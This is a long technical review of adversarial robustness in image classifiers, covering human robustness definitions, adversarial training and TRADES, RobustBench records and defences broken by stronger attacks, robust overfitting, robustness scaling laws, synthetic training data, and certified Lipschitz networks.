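The correct label of a photograph is usually whatever people say it shows, so people are robust partly by definition. How far this holds depends on which of two definitions of robust error from Bubeck and colleagues one uses. The first compares the classifier's answer with the correct label of the altered picture. If human judgement sets that label and the classifier is a person, the error is zero even when the attacker may paint over the whole picture. In their proofs, and in benchmarks such as RobustBench, the correct answer is instead the label of the original picture. If an attacker turns a cat into a dog, a person who answers "dog" is then counted as wrong.

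Under this second definition, people can't be robust on all images. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, imagine a person in a room who labels each picture that appears on a screen, unless it looks like static. A computer stores each answer, so the same picture always gets the same one. This setup is a classifier, so a version of the isoperimetric inequality applies to it. If at least half of all possible 224 by 224 colour pictures look like static, their theorem implies that an attacker can turn at least 97% of the labelled pictures into unlabelled ones by altering at most 584 of the 150,528 colour values. With 8-bit colour, an ℓ2 change of about 6 is also enough, which is roughly the ℓ2 size of changing every value by 4/255.

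The theorem counts all possible pictures equally, and photographs are a tiny share of them, so most of the labelled pictures are presumably noise in which someone can just make out an object. Dai and Gifford's illustration is more familiar, though. Drawing a few thin lines over a photograph changes few pixels, but it makes people see a parachute. Dai and Gifford conclude that a vision system that matches human vision should also be sensitive to such changes.

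*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that successful attacks at 8/255, the usual budget, "not infrequently" changed what people saw in a similar way. The benchmark counts the human answer on those pictures as an error, so human robust accuracy on the benchmark is below 100%.

The first definition makes the right answer whatever people see, so the existence argument becomes almost, but not entirely, trivial. People are then a robust classifier, and the third premise makes them an efficient one. No better attack could refute this, because whatever people saw afterwards would be correct. The weak point is that individuals disagree. On the pictures that Reznik and colleagues built to divide robust networks, people did not always side with the majority of other observers. If the majority's considered judgement sets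 the label, an individual who glances at the picture can be wrong, and how often an attacker can cause this is again a question for experiments.

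## What adversarial training has achieved and where it still fails

Adversarial training shows how much robustness a known, feasible algorithm can achieve. Between 2017 and 2024, it raised the record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44% to 74%. The remaining errors, and how they arise during training, are evidence about what is still missing.

### One step of training

For each image x in a batch, the program picks a random starting point x′ within the perturbation budget and then repeats the PGD update:

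x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y)) )

The gradient ∇L measures how strongly the loss responds to each colour value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each response, α is the step size, and Π moves any value too far from the original image back to the edge of the budget. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Seven steps can move a value by 14/255, nearly the full width of the allowed range, 16/255.

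The program then treats the m attacked images as ordinary training images and adjusts the weights, with a step size η:

θ ← θ − η · (1/m) · Σᵢ ∇L(θ, x′ᵢ, yᵢ)

This time the gradient measures how the loss responds to each weight. By Danskin's theorem, a small enough step against this gradient lowers the worst-case loss, even though new weights also change which attack is worst, if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for ReLU networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

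The training attack has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on single-step attacks at this budget, the networks resisted those attacks but not PGD. The network also has to be large enough. Some small networks that classified well after ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as a weight update. Seven attack steps and one update therefore take about eight times as much computation as an ordinary training step. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) report in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that training typically slows more than tenfold. The slowdown is a constant factor, so it doesn't make learning computationally hard, and some variants need less computation. On RobustBench, a 2019 variant designed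 for speed has a robust accuracy of 44.83%, slightly above the 44.04% of Mądry's network.

### Trading clean accuracy for robust accuracy

Zhang and colleagues also changed the loss. They started by splitting the robust error into two parts:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within the attacker's reach of its decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, minimises the average of a loss with one term for each part. With N(x) for the network's output, it is

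L(N(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(N(x), N(x′)).

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any change the attack makes to the output, whether or not the original answer was right, so it needs no label. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between them. The attack has to start slightly away from x, because at x the two outputs are equal and the gradient is zero.

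On CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased a ResNet-18's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered its clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, the same change lowered clean accuracy by only about 0.2 points.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict between accuracy and robustness with a line cut into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no mistakes on unaltered points, but an attacker can push every point into the next stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker. The conflict arises because the two classes lie within the attacker's reach of each other. This is a poor model of CIFAR-10, where Yang and colleagues found that the distance between even the closest images of different classes is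 more than three times the largest distance at which an attacker could merge them.

### The record on CIFAR-10

The table lists four successive milestones on RobustBench, all at 8/255 in ℓ∞. WideResNets are wide convolutional networks whose names give the number of layers, then the width.

| Year | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
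| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

In Zhang and colleagues' terms, ordinary error fell from 12.9% to 6.3% and boundary error fell from 43.1% to 20.0%. Progress was about seven percentage points a year up to 2020 but has slowed to about two a year since.

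Much of the gain came with extra images. RobustBench also lists a version of the 2020 network trained without the additional photographs, which has a robust accuracy of 57.14%. The best entry without extra photographs or synthetic images, from 2024, reaches 58.09%. Researchers using only the original 50,000 images have therefore gained 14 points over Mądry's network. The other 16 points came with additional images, larger networks and longer training.

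Wu and colleagues reported the highest figure outside the leaderboard, 74.97%, at the 2025 AAAI conference. Their network is a vision transformer, which compares all parts of an image with one another instead of scanning small patches. They trained it with TRADES, using ten attack steps and mostly synthetic images.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best entry on RobustBench has 42.66% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255, and Wu and colleagues report 44.07%. For ImageNet at 4/255, Bunzel gives 62.12% as the highest listed figure.

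None of these records is recent. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest network on RobustBench dated from 2024. Researchers still publish new training methods, but many test them on smaller, older networks. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes a comparison with another 2026 method, which keeps less than 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10.

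### Records that fell under better attacks

In 2024 another entry seemed to have passed the 73.71% record, with 75.28% under AutoAttack. *MeanSparse*, by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, added an operator to networks that had already gone through adversarial training. For each channel of a layer's features, the operator takes the average value over the training set and replaces any value close to it with the average itself. The idea was that small variations around the average carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them.

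The operator also disrupts gradient-based attacks. Its output is constant near the average, so the gradient there is zero and doesn't show an attacker how to change the image. A better attack calculates gradients with a smooth substitute for the operator but still tests the altered image on the real network. This attack reduced the robust accuracy of all three MeanSparse entries on the two CIFAR leaderboards to below that of the networks they were built on.

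| Dataset | Original network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The ImageNet figure of 62.12% also comes from a MeanSparse network, so it may be too high. When Amini and colleagues first published the method in June 2024, the ImageNet record without it was 59.56%.

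Similarly, a 2021 entry added a new kind of block to a network with 66.56% robust accuracy and scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. But attacks computed on the original network and transferred to the new one reduced its accuracy to 64.20%. Earlier defences did much worse. Zhang and colleagues list five from 2017 and 2018 that obscured their gradients, and better attacks reduced their accuracy to between 0% and 15%.

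The figures for plain adversarial training have been much more stable. For single networks without such additions, no later attack recorded on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has lowered the AutoAttack result by more than 0.13 points. The 73.71% is still an upper bound, but probably a close one. PGD alone is less reliable. Reznik and colleagues re-tested robust ImageNet networks on 1,000 images, and for eleven of the networks AutoAttack gave results 2.3 to 6.0 points below those of a PGD attack.

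Several methods seemed to raise robust accuracy without more data or much more computing, but the apparent gains turned out to be evaluation errors. Real gains of this kind would have supported the view that researchers simply haven't found the right algorithm yet.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained networks on four RobustBench leaderboards with that of ordinary networks. The table shows the average drop in clean accuracy in percentage points.

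| Benchmark | Robust networks | Loss against the same or a related design | Loss against the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

About half of the comparisons by network design use a related network because nobody had published the clean accuracy of the exact one. With exact matches only, the accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points, and the other figures change by half a point or less. Bunzel takes the MeanSparse network's reported robust accuracy of 75.28% at face value and therefore names the wrong network as the most robust on CIFAR-10. This error doesn't affect the table because clean accuracy is measured without an attack.

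The averages include many old networks, and the loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time. The clean accuracy of the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks averages 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary network, compared with 12.0 points for all 98. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer has a clean accuracy of 95.76%, about a point higher than the ordinary WideResNet that RobustBench uses for comparison, though the best ordinary network reaches 99.5%.

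Clean and robust accuracy both rose between 2017 and 2024, so robustness does not require a fixed loss of clean accuracy. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) attributes the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to a shortage of data. The gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarially trained networks shrank as the researchers trained on larger subsets of the data, and they extrapolated that enough images would eliminate it.

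### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks can usually train indefinitely without getting worse on new images, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that prolonged adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy on new images. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data and reduced the size of the weight updates after 100 and 150 passes. Robust accuracy on test images jumped to 56.8% just after the first reduction and then declined to 48.6%, while robust accuracy on training images kept rising. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

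| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

These accuracies were measured under PGD, so AutoAttack would give lower ones. For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training an existing robust network, and the results varied a lot from one pass to the next.

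On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%, while robust accuracy fell by eight points. The network still recognised the test images, but more of them were close enough to its decision boundary for an attack to change their classification. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tracked the test images that a network classified robustly at its best point in training but not at the end. Its accuracy on these images was high without an attack and close to zero at the full perturbation budget. The proposed explanation is that the network memorises noise in the training images, which an attacker can then exploit. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that networks began to memorise hard images when test robustness started to fall.

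Overfitting also varies with the size of the perturbation budget. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found it much less pronounced at 2/255 than at larger budgets.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the version of the network that scored highest. With early stopping, Mądry's original method did as well as TRADES on the same network design. Its robust accuracy under PGD was 57.7%, compared with the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. TRADES had also relied on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, its robust accuracy dropped from 55.9% to 49.4%. They concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the recent gains from new training algorithms.

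Penalizing large weights, hiding random patches of the images, and blending pairs of images each failed to do significantly better than early stopping. Larger networks were more robust but also overfitted. The only clear improvement came from adding 500,000 photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier. Combined with early stopping, these raised a small network's best robust accuracy from 53.3% to 59.8%.

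With enough training images, overfitting may no longer be a problem. Wu and colleagues trained with 50 million synthetic images and kept the final version of each network rather than an earlier one. Training their larger transformer five times as long raised its robust accuracy from 72.2% to 75.0%.

### What the errors imply for the hardness account

In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, robust accuracy was nearly perfect on the training images but about 50 points lower on the test images. Gradient descent therefore had no difficulty minimising the robust loss on the training images, but it failed to find weights that were as robust on new images. Clean accuracy on the test images was about 87%, so most of the failure concerned robustness.

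This rules out one simple version of the hardness account, in which no feasible algorithm can fit the attacked training images. The tagged generator task shows that another version is still possible. Suppose a program stores every training string with its label and gives an attacked string the label of the closest stored one. Long random strings are almost never close together, so the program would label nearly every training string correctly under any attack that flips a few bits. On new strings it could only guess, with about 50% accuracy. This computationally hard task would therefore allow training accuracy close to 100% alongside poor test accuracy, much like the results for Schmidt's network. The hard part is finding, among the many classifiers that fit the training data, one that generalises.

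Other results from adversarial training suggest that computational hardness does not explain all of the missing accuracy. In the experiment by Rice and colleagues, gradient descent reached weights with 56.8% robust accuracy, but further training lowered that accuracy by eight points. The better weights were therefore feasible to find. Training on extra photographs also helped, whereas in the generator task no practical number of extra examples would lift an efficient learner above chance. This favours the data explanation, though extra images might compensate for a search that would be infeasible without them.

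*Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews other possible explanations of the gap, including limits on what networks can express and the way the weights move during training. A network too small to represent a robust classifier could memorise its training set and still fail on new images, even if nothing prevented a larger network from learning one.

Moreover, the diagnosis comes from networks trained on 50,000 images. A network trained on 300 million synthetic images has far less opportunity to memorise them, so the 20 points that the current record holder loses under attack may have another cause. If such a network also did poorly on attacked versions of its training images, the problem would be fitting them after all, because of the network's size, training time or algorithm.

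### Outside the trained budget

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change the network trained on. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply against attacks slightly larger than that.

Changing the norm can have the same effect, because each norm allows changes that the others forbid. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the colour values, so changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ1 length of about 96. An attacker with an ℓ1 limit of 10 can make far less total change, but can turn ten colour values from 0 to 1. Each of those changes is about 32 times the largest change allowed in ℓ∞ training at 8/255. Similarly, an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 lets the attacker change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

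In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) tested ten ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks against attacks in several norms. Their accuracy averaged over the norms was 12.3 points lower than their ℓ∞ accuracy, and their accuracy in the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. ℓ1 attacks did the most damage to the networks examined norm by norm. These figures are rough because some of the accuracies Talluri lists belong to different networks on RobustBench, and because the size of any drop depends on the budgets the tester chooses for the other norms. Talluri also cites MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark by Dai and others that tested 16 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Under the worst combination, the networks did worse than random guessing.

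Such failures are weak evidence about computational hardness, because the training loss didn't include these other kinds of attack. Ordinary networks are fragile for the same reason. But the failures suggest that robust networks recognise objects differently from people. Someone looking at a small picture of a cat with ten altered colour values would see a cat with a few specks on it. A network that relied on the same shapes as people do should also be able to ignore the specks, even if it had never trained on them.

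## How robustness grows with compute, model size and data

The most robust CIFAR-10 networks are larger than earlier ones and are trained on far more images. To estimate how much more robustness could be gained this way, researchers train many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, measure how robust each one is, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. They can then calculate how much more compute, data or model size each further point of robust accuracy would require. If the hardness account is right, that amount should climb steeply.

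### A scaling law for adversarial training

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gives the most detailed scaling law for CIFAR-10. The team also trained the network that holds the record of 73.71%.

They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, covering 233 combinations of network and dataset. The images came from three generative models, one of which they ran at five levels of quality. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and their generators' scores ranged from 35.5 down to 1.65.

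The formula that they fitted for the loss L on attacked test images is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow. E stays, however large both become. B and E depend on the quality of the images:

B = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28)

E = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

Most of the constants come from 40 training runs with the best generator. Two come from runs with other generators. The formula then accurately predicted the loss for two generators that the researchers had left out of the fit. To turn a loss into robust accuracy, they fitted a straight line:

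robust accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L.

The accuracy here is under a 40-step PGD attack, which usually gives a figure about one point higher than AutoAttack.

The record network has 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. At an FID of 1.65, the formula's three terms for this network are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. They add up to 0.695, which converts to a robust accuracy of 73.7%. AutoAttack measured 73.71%, so the network did about a point better than the formula implies, possibly because one in eight of its training images was an original photograph.

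Training costs about 7,822 · N · D arithmetic operations, which for this network is

7,822 × (3.66 × 10⁸) × (5 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.4 × 10²¹.

The usual figure for language models is only 6 · N · D. Part of the difference is that a convolutional layer applies each weight at many positions in the image. The rest comes from the attacks. Ordinary training on one image takes as much computation as running the network three times. This form of adversarial training takes the equivalent of 27 runs: 20 for ten attack steps, one for the output on the unaltered image, two to calculate the loss and four to work out how to change the weights.

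The formula also gives the best balance between N and D for a fixed amount of computation. As computation increases, the best values of N and D grow at about the same rate. By this rule, the record network of 2023, with 267 million weights, was too large for the number of images it trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights, and its robust accuracy was 0.9 points higher.

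### What the missing accuracy would cost

According to the formula, an infinitely large network would recover about 4 of the record network's missing 26 points. Unlimited images from the same generator would recover another 6, and a perfect generator 6 more. The remaining 10 points come from the constant 0.48 in E, and no amount of scale would recover them.

The table applies the published constants to larger amounts of computation, divided between N and D in the best way.

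| Operations | Robust accuracy, best present generator | Robust accuracy, perfect generator |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 73% | 78% |
| 10²⁴ | 79% | 84% |
| 10²⁷ | 82% | 87% |
| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
| no limit | 84% | 90% |

The part of the loss above E is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.117, so halving that part takes roughly 370 times as much computation.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network would need about 10³⁰ operations to match human accuracy, even with unlimited perfect data. That is 700 million times what the record network used, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of 2024. According to the formula, the best network for that much compute would have about 3 trillion weights and train on about 45 trillion images. The match would only be approximate, because the formula's ceiling is slightly below their estimate of human accuracy, 90.46%, and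 the curve comes within two percentage points of that figure without reaching it.

I would not put much weight on any exact figure so far outside the measured range, and the ceiling is especially doubtful.

The conversion from loss to accuracy cannot stay linear down to zero loss, because it would then give an accuracy of 126%. The perfect generator is also an idealisation. A program that replayed the 50,000 training photographs would have an FID of zero against them but add no new data.

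The ceiling depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a plain power law, which lacks the term E and so has no ceiling, to the best runs at each level of computation. For 10²⁵ operations and one of their better generators, it predicts a loss of 0.50 (88% robust accuracy), while their two formulas with such a term predict 0.61 (80%) and 0.63 (79%). Runs of up to about 10²¹ operations aren't enough to determine which formula is right. Any ceiling for WideResNets trained this way could also differ from that of another method.

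### Attacked images that no longer show their class

One reason to expect a ceiling is that the benchmark includes invalid adversarial images, which people no longer recognize as their original class.

To find out how common these images are, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked test images that the record network misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, assigned each image to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people also labelled the unaltered versions.

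People labelled the attacked images correctly 64% of the time on average, about 25 percentage points less than the unaltered ones. GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. In 39% of the 727 invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network. One attacked horse, for example, looked like a dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

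Bartoldson and colleagues then estimated human accuracy on the whole test set by assuming that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right.

| | All 10,000 attacked images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Record network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Removing the invalid images raises both figures by about six points, so the network remains 17 points behind people. Invalid images account for 28% of the network's errors, and the other 1,902 are on images that at least some raters could still read.

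Some of the human errors would occur without the attack. People mislabelled about 11% of the unaltered versions, which accounts for roughly 3 of the 9.5 points they lose. The images are only 32 pixels wide, and the ones the network misclassifies seem to include many that are hard to recognize even when unaltered.

The study used only three human raters, all colleagues who knew the dataset and the purpose of the test. Its assumption about the other 7,371 images is also generous. If people got only 95% of them right, their overall accuracy would be 87%. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that because the attack targeted the network, their figures don't show how people would do against an attack aimed at humans. Laboratory experiments on perception have tried to answer that question.

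They take the match between estimated human accuracy and the formula's 90% ceiling as support for both. The match may be a coincidence, because another of their formulas puts the ceiling at 87%. Invalid images also don't prove that every classifier must fail. A classifier could still call the dog-like horse a horse, which the benchmark scores as correct, as long as the attacker couldn't also turn a picture of a real dog into the same image. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured suggest that an attacker could rarely do this.

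Invalid images may also make training worse. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that the ten-step training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog. Training still teaches the network to confidently label this image "horse". The researchers suggest removing such images from training as well as from the benchmark.

### Other scaling studies

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues had earlier reached a more pessimistic result in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the network size, loss, number of attack steps and training length. Some networks were also trained on a million synthetic images. The best robust accuracy grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.01. Under this law, ten times as much compute raises an accuracy of 60% by only 1.4 points, and raising it from 60% to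 74% takes about a billion times as much.

The following year's record shows how badly such a law can extrapolate. The largest networks of Debenedetti and colleagues needed roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ operations and reached 59.92%. The record-holding network used about 35 times as much computation. Their law predicts 62% for that amount, but the network reached nearly 74%. The main change was in the data, from one million synthetic images to 300 million better ones. Debenedetti and colleagues had noticed that accuracy grew faster with computation when they used synthetic images.

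Their 59.92% also fell short of the published 63.58% they were trying to reproduce with the same settings, and they could not find the reason. The 3.7-point gap is larger than the gain their law predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation.

On ImageNet, researchers can add real photographs instead of synthetic ones. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers on up to 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. To save compute, they did most of the training on smaller versions of the images with one- or two-step attacks, then trained briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. Otherwise, the largest run would have needed about 20 times as much compute. The table shows robust accuracy at 4/255 under a 20-step PGD attack.

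| Network | Largest source of training images | Approximate computation, relative to first row | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ImageNet (1.3 million) | 1 | 52.5% |
| Large | ImageNet (1.3 million) | 3 | 54.7% |
| Huge | ImageNet (1.3 million) | 11 | 54.9% |
| Large | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 3 | 56.1% |
| Huge | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 16 | 60.5% |
| Large | LAION (400 million) | 18 | 62.2% |
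| Huge | DataComp (1.3 billion) | 77 | 68.2% |

With only the original ImageNet photographs, using eleven times as much computation raised accuracy by 2.4 points. Switching the Large network to the bigger ImageNet-21K collection added 1.4 points without more computation. Data and computation grow together in the last rows of the table, so their effects can't be separated there, but accuracy was still rising at the largest scale the researchers tried.

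Their best network has a billion weights and reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. It used about 12 times as much computation as the previous best, which reached 59.6%. Its accuracy against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, which it had not trained on, was about 14 and 13 points higher than that of any earlier network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used synthetic images and ways to reduce overfitting to reach a similar 71.54% on ImageNet.

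In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 existing vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They shifted colours, overlaid geometric patterns, pasted in objects, and used blurred, noisy or artistic versions of images, then measured how often a model's correct answers became wrong. The failure rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in the number of weights. But larger models usually train on more data. When they fitted both factors together, the reduction associated with data shrank to 0.5 points, while the reduction associated with size fell only to 12.5.

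These figures measure a different kind of robustness from the CIFAR-10 laws. The changes were large and visible, and nobody searched for the worst change for a given model. A network can do well on this test and still have no robust accuracy against PGD, so the finding that size matters far more than data doesn't contradict the ImageNet results.

The most recent measurements come from a case study in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) on language models trained to detect spam. It measures how much computation adversarial training needs to push an attack's success rate below 10%. That computation grew roughly as the model's size to the power 0.6, while the computation for the original training grew in proportion to size. When adversarial training used a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the target. Text is too different from images for the exponent to carry over, but the study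 shows that a fixed level of robustness can take a smaller share of the total computation as models grow.

### Whether a steep price is a sign of hardness

The results fit a shortage of data better than they fit the idea that robust classifiers don't exist or are infeasible to run. More and better images helped in every study of adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 formula has a ceiling, as one would expect if no robust classifier existed, but the ceiling rises from 84% to 90% as the generator improves, and the ImageNet results have not levelled off yet. If robust classifiers were infeasible to run, network size should be the main limit, but it doesn't seem to be. In the formula, size accounts for only 4 of the 26 points the record network is missing, and a network less than a third as large as the 2023 record holder beat it with the same computation.

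The price does rise steeply, as the hardness account predicts. But a power law is not what complexity theorists mean by hard. Suppose a learner has to bring the loss to within η of its floor E. Under the fitted law, the computation it needs is proportional to

(1/η)^8.5.

The required compute is polynomial in 1/η. Reducing η from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies it by about 300 million. If compute grew exponentially, as 2^(1/η), the same reduction would multiply it by 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷. Demanding ever lower error is one way to turn CIFAR-10 into a growing family of problems. Under the fitted law, solving these problems takes a lot of compute but is feasible, at least down to the error floor. Language models follow laws of the same form on unaltered text, and few people take this as evidence that language is infeasible to learn.

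The measurements cannot rule out formal hardness either. The largest amount of computation they cover is only about 6,000 times the smallest, and over so short a range an exponential can look much like a power law. Hardness could also contribute to the roughly 10 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 that the formula treats as unrecoverable. In the artificial hard tasks, every feasible learner's accuracy stays level however much data and computation it gets, so if part of CIFAR-10 were hard in the same way, feasible learners would hit a ceiling there too. But most of those 10 points could have another cause, since invalid images make up 7% of the test set and people misread about another 3% without any attack.

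That leaves the milder version of the account, in which robust learning takes a large polynomial amount of computation. An exponent of 8.5 would fit this version well, but it describes only one training method, and a defender would have to argue that no other method has a lower exponent. The law of Debenedetti and colleagues implied that robustness required far more computation, and it failed within a year, once researchers changed the data.

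### What the gains from synthetic images imply

Synthetic images allow a sharper test, because a generative model trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images can produce 50 million more without adding any new observations. Its output depends only on those images, the program's design and some random numbers.

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used generated images and no external dataset. The images came from EDM, a diffusion model trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and it makes new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. With 50 million of these images, a network reached 70.69% robust accuracy, compared with 58.09% for the best network on the leaderboard that used only the photographs. The photographs therefore held information useful for robustness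 that ordinary adversarial training had failed to extract.

The Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues shows why the gain from synthetic data counts against a simple shortage of data as the explanation. In that task, no learner can resist the attack if it has too few examples, however it uses them. A learner could estimate the two Gaussian clouds and draw a million new points from its estimate, but those points would only repeat the errors in the estimate. Synthetic data can help only a learner that has not yet made full use of the real data. On CIFAR-10, about 12 points of robust accuracy evidently came from making fuller use of the real data.

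The remaining points may still need new data. The result also fits part of the hardness account, since extracting the information took extra computation, but the amount was feasible. *Refining Generative Process with Discriminator Guidance in Score-based Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports about 480 hours on a single AI chip for training EDM and about one hour for generating 50,000 images. A generator combined with adversarial training is a better learning algorithm for the same photographs, so these 12 points fit the view that researchers had not yet found the right algorithm.

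The generator has built-in assumptions, since its designers chose an architecture and a training task that suit pictures after years of experience with other pictures. These assumptions matter little for the hardness account, because a learning algorithm may contain any general assumptions. It would matter if the generator contained information from other photographs.

One of the three generators behind the current record relies on images from outside CIFAR-10. EDM and PFGM++ learned from CIFAR-10 alone, but the third uses the method of Kim and colleagues, which adds a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real images from generated ones and steers the generator towards more realistic pictures. Kim and colleagues built the discriminator on a classifier trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs, and it worked better than one trained from scratch. This generator produced about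 30% of the record network's synthetic images. The effect on the record is probably small, since the scaling law predicts a drop of only about 0.3 points if all the images had EDM's quality instead, but the 70.69% network is still the cleaner evidence.

In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues also raise the concern that large synthetic datasets may inflate robustness scores because their images closely resemble the test images. A dataset of hundreds of millions of images will contain some that are close to almost any test image. If the generator was trained without the test set, this resemblance comes from what it learned from the training images, so the gain on CIFAR-10 is legitimate, but it might be smaller on images from another source.

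The artificial hard tasks behave differently. In the parity-check task of Degwekar and colleagues, a learner can also generate as many new examples as it likes, but none of them makes the hidden small checks easier to find. If photographs were like that task, 50 million synthetic images would not have raised robust accuracy.

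## Other ways of building robust image classifiers

The networks that gained from synthetic images still learned by adversarial training. Methods that work on other principles are a better test of whether a good algorithm exists but hasn't been found.

### Classifiers that come with a proof

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, because a stronger attack may still cause new errors. Certified methods prove that no change up to a stated size can alter the label a network gives a particular image. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a certificate shows only that an answer is stable. A network that confidently labels a cat "dog" can have a valid certificate for that label.

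The 1-Lipschitz networks that Prach and Lampert trained get their certificates from a limit on the Lipschitz constant L, the most by which a network can magnify a change to its input. The network gives each class a score, and no change can alter the label if its ℓ2 length is at most

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

If the network's Lipschitz constant L is 1 and its top two scores differ by 0.4, no perturbation of length up to 0.28, or about 72/255, can change the label. Calculating this bound takes a single run of the network.

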